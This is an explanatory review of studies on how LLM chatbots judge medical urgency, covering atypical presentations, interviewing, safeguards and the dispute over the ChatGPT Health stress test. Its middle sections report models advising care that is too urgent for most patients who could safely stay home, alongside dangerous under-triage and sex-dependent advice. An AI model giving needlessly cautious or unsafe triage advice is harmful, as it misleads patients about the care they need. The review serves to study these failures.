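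When the transcript held 40% of the history or less, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in 100% of the brain bleeds where the test is normally needed. This is the study's most alarming number, but it must rest on a handful of patients, because the 1,000 consultations included only about 30 bleeds of any kind and, across all transcripts, GPT-5.2 gave this advice in only 12.5% of the bleeds that normally need the test. A more telling result is that the models often gave a firm yes or no on the test even when the transcript left out when the headache started. Doctors typically use the test between 12 hours and 14 days after the headache starts, so nobody can decide on it without knowing that time.

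Missing facts don't explain every failure. Both models were good at diagnosing idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that can cause blindness. But for patients with signs of raised pressure, neither ever recommended a lumbar puncture, which confirms the diagnosis and can relieve the pressure. GPT-5.2 also gave unsafe advice on urgency to 23.5% of women with an emergency and 7.3% of men with one. Differences in the emergencies women and men had could explain part of that gap.

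Griot and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar weakness in how models answer exam questions. Their test, MetaMedQA, includes some questions that lack the information needed to answer them. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, almost all the models failed to recognise these questions and answered them with full confidence.

Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with 1,373 questions, and GPT-5.5 recognised 56.2% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 25.9% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small, older model. Models can now recognise some missing information, but GPT-5.5 still missed it in more than two in five of these questions. Gaps are also easier to notice in an exam question than in a chat with someone who seems to have finished describing the problem.

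### Whether asking helps

The obvious remedy is to have the system ask questions. Breda and colleagues at Google tested this between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned 13,917 Americans to describe their symptoms, through the Fitbit app, to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. Two asked about the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. The other two chose their own questions.

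The researchers counted an answer as correct if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a clinician. All four interviewing versions did better than the user-led one. Those using standard topics were correct 77.5% of the time and those choosing their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Breda and colleagues put the average gain from interviewing at 27.57%, which implies that the user-led version was correct about 59% of the time if the gain is relative, or 47% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the improvement is large given that only the model's instructions changed.

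The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, 9% of the total, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or badly remembered. They also excluded conversations that contained too little information for a plausible list, which matter most here. However, accuracy was similar, at 72.6%, among 1,509 people from a general survey panel, so the results don't seem limited to people who wear fitness trackers.

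Three family doctors also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of five diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were more often correct, especially where the doctors had little confidence in theirs. Breda and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot copes well with limited information. But the doctors worked from the chatbot's interview and couldn't ask their own questions, so the comparison tests only how well each interpreted a finished history. It doesn't show that the chatbot would beat a doctor in a consultation.

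Both this result and the failures that Auger and Scott found can be true, although they seem to conflict. Breda and colleagues suggest that the model may succeed partly by choosing the illnesses that most often cause a given set of symptoms, although they doubt that this explains all of its success. For ordinary app users, a list of five common illnesses will usually include the right one. The same approach would miss a brain bleed described as an ordinary headache, but such cases are too rare to change an average based on 1,228 people. Auger and Scott deliberately made emergencies common, so their study exposes the problem, but they did not let the models ask questions. Neither study measured how many emergencies a good interview would catch that would otherwise be missed.

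Asking questions doesn't always help, either. MediQ, a 2024 test, let models request more information about a patient. Simply telling them to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse, according to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). These models were older and had much less detailed instructions than the interviewing versions of the Google chatbot, but the quality of the questions probably matters too. *PSEBench* (2026), a test on reports of safety incidents in healthcare, includes 1,362 cases with a missing fact. The leading models, including GPT-5.5, asked roughly one question per case. Three models specialised for medicine almost never asked any. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, usually asked four or more but rarely found the missing fact.

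The better models seem to know what to ask, but they are less reliable at recognizing that they need to ask. In *ELICITED* (2026), where models interviewed a simulated patient, most of them chose similar important questions early. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on conversations between patients and a triage chatbot, and the most common error was to treat a vague description as enough and give advice on care or monitoring. A patient who accepts that advice may leave before mentioning how long the symptoms have lasted or what other illnesses they have.

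*PatientAgentBench* (2026) found much the same inconsistency. It tests whether a system asks two or three targeted questions before recommending a level of care. The strongest general models passed 76 to 88% of the time, but the same model often questioned one patient thoroughly and acted too soon with the next. A model's general ability was also a poor predictor of its triage performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well on safety overall but passed only 36% of the triage tests, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60%. Even weak models reliably escalated clear emergencies, which helps patients who report their red flags but not the woman with the headache, whose emergency would become clear only after the right question.

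Tests of medical AI may overrate the models when an AI system does the grading. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of a user's last message and checked whether models noticed that something might be missing. GPT-5.5, for example, responded to one shortened message with a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression. A human panel that included two independent clinicians judged 23 of 50 such responses inappropriate. Four AI graders, working separately, each passed 10 to 16 of those 23.

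## Atypical presentations and how a system can detect them

Asking better questions doesn't help much if the true answers point away from the disease. Someone having a heart attack may say, correctly, that their chest doesn't hurt. This is an *atypical presentation*, in which a disease appears without its textbook signs or with misleading ones. Some atypical presentations are common, despite the name. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, from the main European and American heart societies, discourages using "typical" and "atypical" for heart attack symptoms. Women's symptoms get the "atypical" label more often than men's, and the label may delay their diagnosis.

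### Heart attacks without pain, infections without fever

Altstidl, Günes-Altan and colleagues studied 888 people with a kind of heart attack that often leaves no clear trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG) (*Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, 2025). Of these, 19% had no pain, pressure or tightness in the chest. Most of this group were short of breath, and the rest had symptoms such as stomach pain, dizziness or nausea. Chest discomfort was absent in 26% of patients with diabetes and 16% of those without, and in 24% of women and 17% of men. Patients with anaemia or an irregular heart rhythm were also less likely to have chest discomfort. The true share without it may be higher, because the study included only people whose doctors had already suspected a heart attack and sent them for a catheter examination.

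*Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* (Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,418 calls to medical phone lines in Copenhagen about people who turned out to be having a heart attack. Call handlers recorded a main symptom other than chest pain in 24% of the calls. They sent an emergency ambulance to 40% of these patients, compared with 90% of those with chest pain. Calls about patients without chest pain were also more likely to have gone to the non-emergency line, which suggests that many callers didn't realise how serious the problem was.

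Fever is a similarly unreliable sign of serious infection in older people. *Comparing the Prognostic Impacts of Delayed Administration of Appropriate Antimicrobials* (Hsueh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,363 people aged 65 or over who came to three Taiwanese emergency departments with bacteria in their blood. In 27% of them, body temperature stayed below 38°C for the first day. Such patients may seem only drowsy or confused. Those in the study were older on average than the patients with fever, were more likely to live in nursing homes, and waited longer for an effective antibiotic.

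Patients without the expected sign were much more likely to die:

| Study | Missing sign | Share without it | Deaths without it | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altstidl and colleagues, deaths in hospital | Chest discomfort | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| Møller and colleagues, deaths within 30 days among ambulance patients | Chest pain | 24% | 13% | 3% |
| Hsueh and colleagues, deaths within 30 days | Fever | 27% | 38% | 10% |

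Delayed treatment explains only part of the difference. Patients with chest discomfort typically had the catheter procedure 5 hours after diagnosis, while those who were only breathless waited almost 24 hours. But Altstidl and colleagues estimated that this wait accounted for about 8% of the extra deaths and serious complications. Patients without chest discomfort were also older and sicker to begin with. Among the older people with infections, the risk of death was nearly four times as high in those without fever. After Hsueh and colleagues adjusted for other differences, including how ill the patients were on arrival, it was only 1.7 times as high. An AI system that recognised all of these patients would save some of them, but far fewer than one would expect from the raw death rates.

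### Why ranking by likelihood misses them

A system can estimate every probability correctly and still give dangerous advice if it ranks causes only by how likely they are. Suppose 5% of 70-year-olds who suddenly become breathless are having a heart attack. Suppose also that 19% of those having one have no chest discomfort, compared with 90% of those who aren't. A patient's report of no chest discomfort then multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 19% ÷ 90%, or about 0.21, and the probability falls from 5% to 1.1%. Heart attack would now rank well down the list of likely causes, below a chest infection. But 1.1% is still above the 1% threshold for urgent assessment that applies when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

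Training data can make a model more likely to miss atypical heart attacks. Textbooks describe the classic signs, and medical records include a heart attack only if someone diagnosed it. If doctors overlooked painless heart attacks in the past, the records may list those patients under indigestion or exhaustion, and a model trained on those records will learn the same mistake. Average scores can hide this failure, because a system that caught every heart attack with chest discomfort and missed all the others would still have a sensitivity of 81%.

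### How current models do on unusual cases

Few tests of current models report results for atypical cases separately, so there is little direct evidence of how well the models handle them. An older study, *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* (2024), found that an AI symptom checker, which was not a modern chatbot, was about 40% less accurate on atypical presentations than on typical ones. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, also did better on textbook emergencies than on subtle ones.

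The most up-to-date test is by Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. In August 2026 they gave 50 written cases to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, three times each. Some cases contained misleading cues, such as a relative who played down the symptoms. The models sent 93% to 100% of the emergencies to an emergency department, and four of the six, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never missed one. Cai and colleagues don't report results for the misleading cases separately, but with totals this high, the models are unlikely to have failed on them often.

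In one of the failures, an atypical case, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had numbness and swelling around the perineum and a low fever, and a cream hadn't helped. These can be early signs of Fournier's gangrene, a form of necrotising fasciitis that affects the genital area. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes and suggested an ordinary clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It advised emergency care only if the fever passed 38.5°C, the swelling spread or the pain became substantial. Two urologists judged that this advice could falsely reassure the patient and delay surgery.

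Rare diseases have been studied more, but a rare disease is not the same as an unusual form of a common one. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026), four models did well on a common lung disease and much worse on a rare disease that affects several organs, even when given all the available information. The comparison covers only one disease of each kind. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that LLMs were less accurate than older software built specifically for rare diseases. Their paper came out in February, before several of the models now in use.

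Written cases may also be easier than real ones, because the author usually knows the diagnosis and includes the details that turned out to matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared such cases with a reconstruction of what was on record when the same patients first arrived. AI agents were 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate on the cases written afterwards. The effect could be especially large for atypical cases, where the important detail often seems irrelevant until someone knows the diagnosis. Breda and colleagues saw a similar drop with Gemini, whose five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 92% of short cases written to test symptom checkers but only 73 to 78% of the study's participants.

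### Who is most affected

A model can also go wrong by relying too heavily on what is typical for a group. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three cheaper models the same symptoms, changing only the patient's age and sex. The patient had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can mean rising pressure inside the skull. Each model answered 30 times per version. The table gives the share of answers that advised going to an emergency department.

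| Model | Woman, 25 | Man, 25 | Woman, 65 | Man, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

Wong's explanation is that for women the models settled on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which mostly affects women of childbearing age and doctors often manage outside hospital. For men they gave more weight to a tumour. But idiopathic intracranial hypertension can cause permanent blindness, and a tumour remains possible in women too.

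This can't be the whole explanation. Gemini mentioned a possible mass in 26 of its 30 answers for the 25-year-old woman and still never sent her to an emergency department. Claude usually gave 38-year-old women the same diagnosis as the younger ones but sent all of the 38-year-olds. The study used only one set of symptoms and had no clinicians answer for comparison, and many of the "doctor's appointment" answers urged a prompt visit. It still shows that stating a patient's sex can greatly change the advice. Auger and Scott found more unsafe advice for women with headache emergencies, with the largest gaps among women aged 30 to 50 and patients whose age was missing.

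Wong recommends judging urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. A system could still use age and sex to add dangerous conditions to the list of conditions to check, as long as it didn't use them to dismiss a condition that the symptoms alone would justify checking. This would cause somewhat more false alarms, because age and sex sometimes make a dangerous illness less likely.

How patients express themselves can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' messages in more emotional or more hesitant language without intending to change the medical facts. GPT-4o, an older model, lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the language was more colourful. Qwen2.5-32B, another older model, lost 13 points on average even in cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same after rewriting. Patients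 who describe illness in an unfamiliar style could therefore get worse advice even when their symptoms are typical.

### Red-flag rules

The simplest safeguard is a fixed list of red flags that overrides the model. If a patient reports a headache that peaked within seconds, the software advises emergency care whatever the model's diagnosis. Developers can inspect such a rule, and it gives the same answer every time. Models still need such rules because they can miss warning signs. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 88% of its answers to high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 78% and Grok 4.1 in 68%. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026) found that a general-purpose LLM repeatedly failed to give urgent advice for red-flag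 symptoms. A fixed rule could have made the software give that advice.

Red-flag rules mostly look for textbook signs, so they miss patients who lack them. A rule that looked for a temperature of 38°C would miss more than a quarter of the older patients studied by Hsueh and colleagues. Doctors' checklists that combine temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count have the same problem. *Evaluation of the clinical characteristics and risk factors for in-hospital mortality* found that older patients with bacteria in the blood who didn't meet such criteria on admission were more likely to die than those who did.

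Adding rules for vaguer symptoms causes more false alarms. The public test for stroke checks for a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech, but a stroke at the back of the brain may cause only dizziness and unsteadiness. A rule that sent everyone with dizziness to hospital would catch more of these strokes, but it would also send a great many people who have a harmless inner-ear problem.

### Ruling out each dangerous condition

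A second method starts from the diseases. For each complaint, the system keeps a list of must-not-miss diagnoses and excludes one only when it has specific evidence against it, so an unanswered question leaves the diagnosis open. Sivanathan and colleagues support this approach. They argue that triage should be based on confidence that the dangerous alternatives have been ruled out, because a system can be quite sure of the most likely diagnosis without ruling them out.

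The system also has to add the risks together. Suppose a patient's symptoms have six dangerous explanations, each with a probability of 0.5%. If the system compares them separately with a 1% threshold, it will dismiss all six. But the chance that the patient has one of them is about 3%, well above the threshold.

Listing a disease is not enough, since the models Auger and Scott tested sometimes listed a brain bleed and then advised against a lumbar puncture. A separate search for unusual diseases can find some more cases, though perhaps not many. In *NSIDDx* (2026), a tool for clinicians in places with few resources, an LLM's five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 75.2% of 500 cases. Adding a search for rare diseases raised this to 78.4%, or about 16 more cases.

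The main difficulty is that symptoms often can't rule out a disease. The absence of pain doesn't rule out a heart attack, and an ECG may not either. Only 47% of the patients studied by Altstidl and colleagues had ECG changes showing that the heart was short of blood. Doctors usually need a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If a chatbot had to be certain that a person wasn't having a heart attack, it would therefore have to send nearly every breathless older person for a blood test.

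### Lower thresholds for people at higher risk

A system can limit those referrals by being more cautious only with people whose illness is more likely to present atypically. In the example of the breathless 70-year-old, not having chest discomfort lowers the chance of a heart attack from 5% to about 0.9% in someone without diabetes, but only to 1.5% in someone with it, because people with diabetes more often have painless heart attacks. Only the person with diabetes stays above a 1% threshold, so the system should require fewer warning signs before sending that person for help.

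Models already make some adjustments like this. GPT-5.2 recommended a CT scan of the head for 88% of the simulated headache patients over 70 and 38% of those under 30. But it failed to recommend an MRI scan in 19% of the brain tumour cases.

Relying on risk groups alone would miss many of these cases. Of the 169 people without chest discomfort in the study by Altstidl and colleagues, 94 didn't have diabetes, so a lower escalation threshold for people with diabetes would not have helped them. The cases are also hard to find among all calls for help. The Copenhagen lines received about 1.6 million calls with usable records in under four years, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 were for the heart attacks without chest pain that Møller and colleagues studied.

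Møller and colleagues also estimated the effect of sending an emergency ambulance to all of those patients, and found no clear improvement in survival. Giving aspirin to everyone in this group who travelled by emergency ambulance and could safely take it might have cut deaths within 30 days from 12.8% to 7.4%. But an ambulance crew would normally give aspirin only if they suspected a heart attack. Raising the urgency may therefore achieve little unless the system also passes on the reason.

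### Findings that don't fit

A system can also test the leading diagnosis against everything the patient reported by estimating how often that diagnosis would cause each finding. If it would rarely cause an important one, the system keeps looking for other explanations. For the man with possible Fournier's gangrene, nerve damage from diabetes could explain numbness but not new swelling and fever. The Swiss patient with necrotising fasciitis had pain out of proportion to the visible illness, which erysipelas doesn't usually cause.

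This check fails if the system gives each finding its own harmless explanation, such as diabetes for the numbness and a minor skin infection for the swelling. Each explanation may be plausible, but they are less likely to all be true at once, so the system should compare the combination with a single disease that explains everything. This is harder in older patients, who often do have several illnesses. For example, confusion in someone with dementia may not seem to need a new explanation even when an infection is causing it. The method also can't help if the patient mentions nothing unusual, as with the woman who described her brain bleed as an ordinary headache.

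### Inputs unlike the training data

Engineers can also try to detect unusual cases statistically, without knowing which disease is involved. They represent each patient as a list of numbers *x* and measure how far it lies from the training cases. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D*, where

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of the training cases, and Σ describes how much each number varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. Fever normally speeds up the heart, so a temperature of 39°C with a slow pulse gives a large distance, even though each may be fairly ordinary on its own. The system might pass a case to a clinician if its distance is greater than that of 99% of the training cases.

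Detecting unfamiliar inputs works best for narrow tools. Software that reads eye photographs, for example, can reject a blurred picture or one from an unfamiliar camera. The method is much less suited to atypical disease, because a patient can be unusual for a heart attack but ordinary for a tired 75-year-old. That patient's data would then resemble training data from people who were well. It is also hard to define what is unfamiliar to an LLM, since LLMs train on an enormous range of text, and a detector may react to spelling or slang instead of the illness. Developers can use a model's own confidence score in the same way, but a model can give a wrong diagnosis a high score when the patient closely resembles a common case.

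### Checking again

The remaining method is to look again as the illness develops. Doctors use *safety-netting* for this, which means telling patients what to watch for, how long to wait and where to go if they get worse or don't improve. A chatbot can do the same, and an app could also message the person the next day to ask how they are.

Models often leave out part of this advice. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), ChatGPT gave complete safety-netting in 73% of the answers that needed it, Gemini in 63% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 50%. These figures are for depression in older people and may not apply to chest or stomach symptoms.

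The advice also has to allow for atypical disease. Claude told the man with possible gangrene to wait for a higher fever or substantial pain before seeking emergency care, but an atypical case may never produce those signs. Better advice would also give a time limit for seeking care that applies even if no new symptom appears. Advice to a breathless person with diabetes should say that a heart attack can happen without chest pain.

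Good advice cannot replace urgent care when the disease progresses quickly. Among the patients without fever in Taiwan, those who waited at least a day for an effective antibiotic died at 1.8 times the rate of those who got one sooner, after adjustment for other risks. Safety-netting also relies on the patient noticing the change. A patient whose infection makes them drowsy and confused may not notice, so the system should ask whether someone else can check on them and recommend an earlier assessment if nobody can.

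## How well chatbots judge urgency, and the dispute over the tests

Researchers usually test chatbots by giving them a complete description of a case and marking the answer, which does not show whether a patient would understand the advice or follow it. Much of the argument about how well chatbots judge urgency comes from two studies published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. In one, members of the public used chatbots to decide what to do about an illness. In the other, researchers questioned a chatbot directly, and critics soon disputed what the result meant.

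### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues ran with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on an internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

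The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often but was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half the time. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

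This is close to the comparison Wachter asks for, between a chatbot and what people would otherwise use, and the chatbots gave no advantage. The result doesn't refute his claim that a chatbot is better than nothing, because the control group could search the web. The participants were also acting, for £2.25, and someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it more fully or take a warning more seriously.

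### Where the conversations broke down

Useful information went missing at two points. When participants described the scenario in their own words, GPT-4o and Llama 3 mentioned a relevant condition about 30 percentage points less often, and Command R+ 18 points less often. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, many participants left it out of their final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message left out important symptoms, and the participant added any of these later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

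The second loss, which occurs when people choose among the model's suggestions, is harder to fix with a better model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 39% correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A doctor would normally tell the patient which possibility matters most and what to do about it.

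The models were also much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency. Given the full scenario, they chose the right action 56% of the time on average, so more than four in ten participants would have done the wrong thing even if they had all described the case perfectly and followed the advice.

All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better with the full scenarios, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users. Breda and colleagues' study of interviewing chatbots gives some reason for optimism about the first loss, but it didn't measure whether people understood the suggestions.

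The researchers also repeated the trial with an LLM playing each participant. These simulated users chose the right action 57% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and their results on a scenario only weakly predicted how real people would do on it. Their success at naming conditions did not predict real people's success. This is a problem for the tests with simulated patients that Sivanathan and colleagues propose. Exam scores were no better at predicting users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about the same conditions while its users scored under 20%.

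### The ChatGPT Health stress test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product, ChatGPT Health, without human users. They ran the test from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after the product's launch. According to their log, it was running on GPT-5-mini, the smaller of the two models that Auger and Scott tested on headaches.

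The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results, pulse and examination findings. They ran each of the 60 resulting vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now.

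In half of the vignettes, three doctors had agreed on a single right answer. The results for these were:

| Right answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

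News reports focused on the chatbot's under-triage of 52% of emergencies, a figure based on 64 responses to only two scenarios. One scenario, a severe asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one answer, the chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of poor breathing, but it took the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The other scenario was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The chatbot under-triaged it in 5 of 32 responses, all in the version that included blood results.

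Later that month, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended going to an emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often it would miss an emergency in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the scenarios rather than sampling them from real patients. In these tests, the chatbot recognised emergencies with dramatic signs but could miss one that was still getting worse.

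For people who could safely stay at home, the chatbot was too cautious 65% of the time. It never sent these patients to an emergency department (Healthcare Brew, 2026), and most of the unnecessary advice was to see a doctor. The largest share of the errors, 31 of 83, came from a scenario about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. Advising that person to see a doctor is defensible, though such advice could lengthen waiting times if millions of people followed it. The chatbot was too cautious in 34% of responses when it had measurements as well as symptoms and history, but in 95% when it had only symptoms and history, which is all most people at home can provide.

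### The relative who plays down the symptoms

The study's other widely reported finding was that ChatGPT Health changed its advice when a friend or relative minimised the symptoms. This happened only in the borderline vignettes, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In those vignettes, the advice differed from the usual answer in 32 of 240 responses with such a comment, compared with 8 of 240 without one. After allowing for differences between vignettes, the odds of a change were 11.7 times as high with the comment.

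The effect is real but less alarming than it sounds. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. The advice nearly always stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In the clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within two days or an emergency department, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 13% of responses with the comment and 18% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that a dismissive relative's comment can stop the chatbot from recognising a clear emergency.

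The researchers found no clear effect of the patient's race or sex either, but there were too few errors to rule out an effect. Wong's later results for young women with headaches are a reason not to be reassured by that.

The results on suicide were more worrying. The team used seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts to test whether ChatGPT Health would display a banner with a crisis line number, and it did so in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the person had thought about a method. The banner appeared every time when the scenario gave only symptoms and never when it added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

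### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

*Nature Medicine* published the peer review of the study, and the reviewers had raised most of the objections that critics made later. One wrote that real users send long, unstructured messages, and that people in an obvious emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. Another objected that the prompt looked nothing like a patient's question and forced the chatbot to pick one answer. That reviewer also pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the researchers hadn't really tested the chatbot 960 times, since race, sex and the other variations mostly made no difference.

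Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by calling the study a stress test, adding the textbook emergencies and listing the forced choice as a limitation. But they argued that tidy, complete vignettes are easier than real messages, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better in real use. This is plausible when messages leave out facts that would make an emergency easier to recognise, but less convincing as a general rule, because in a real conversation the chatbot can ask for those facts. One reviewer asked whether the chatbot's stated confidence predicted its mistakes. That confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it didn't predict errors within the same vignette.

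OpenAI's spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said that only a limited number of people could use the product, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. It told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that it updates the model continuously.

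These are fair points about the test, but they don't show that the product is safe. OpenAI holds the conversations that could show how triage works in practice, and it has since made the health features widely available. However, fewer people were at risk in January than some reports implied. Mount Sinai, where the researchers work, said that about 40 million people were using the tool daily, but Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) attributes that figure to health questions across all of ChatGPT.

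### Letters against free text

The prompt in the ChatGPT Health study gave the chatbot three unusual instructions: rely only on the information in the message, choose a letter from A to D, and choose even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, a reply written in March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued that this exam format had produced many of the errors.

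The researchers tested five models on 17 scenarios. Under the exam format, the models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time. When the same cases were written as everyday messages with no instructions, accuracy rose to 70.1%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points before rounding. The gain was much larger for asthma described in lay language, where the models recommended emergency care in 12 of 25 trials under the exam format and in 20 of 25 without it.

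The researchers then kept the asthma case the same and changed only whether the model had to answer with a letter:

| Model | Emergency care, answering with a letter | Emergency care, answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

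This is strong evidence that a forced choice can make a model's advice look worse than it ordinarily is. For three of the five models, a test that required a letter answer would have recorded a dangerous failure on a case where the model told the patient to go to hospital every time it answered in its own words.

The work by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is weaker evidence about what went wrong in ChatGPT Health. They also ran two models on the original study's asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, using the versions without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 trials, even though it had to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health had got the same asthma prompts wrong in 15 of 16 responses. Since a model from the same company passed under the same format, the format can't be the whole explanation. The smaller model behind the product, or OpenAI's instructions to it, may have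 mattered more.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite pattern. It never missed the critics' asthma case, but with the original prompts it recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 asthma trials and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis trials. The critics' main claim, that models recognised ketoacidosis every time, is therefore true only of their version of the case. When the critics removed the exam instructions from the original prompts step by step, some models improved and others got worse.

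They admit several other limits. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general models instead. LLMs wrote the 17 scenarios, few of which closely matched the originals. Each everyday message still got only one reply, with no follow-up questions. Two LLMs judged which level of care each free-text answer recommended. They agreed 95% of the time, but the study was also testing both of them. The researchers claim only that the 52% figure depends heavily on how the question was put, not that chatbots do better with real patients. Their evidence supports that claim better than it supports their title. Even without the exam format, three in ten answers recommended the wrong level of care.

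Free-form answers are also hard to score. The judges had to identify each answer's main recommendation, which a patient may not find so easily. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply first told them to sit down and drink water, then to call an ambulance if the dizziness was new or severe or came with any of a long list of symptoms. It then listed some harmless causes and ended with the questions needed to decide which advice applied. A dizzy person reading it on a phone might stop after the first line. A judge could reasonably classify the answer as self-care, emergency care or a request for information.

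### The format effect changes direction

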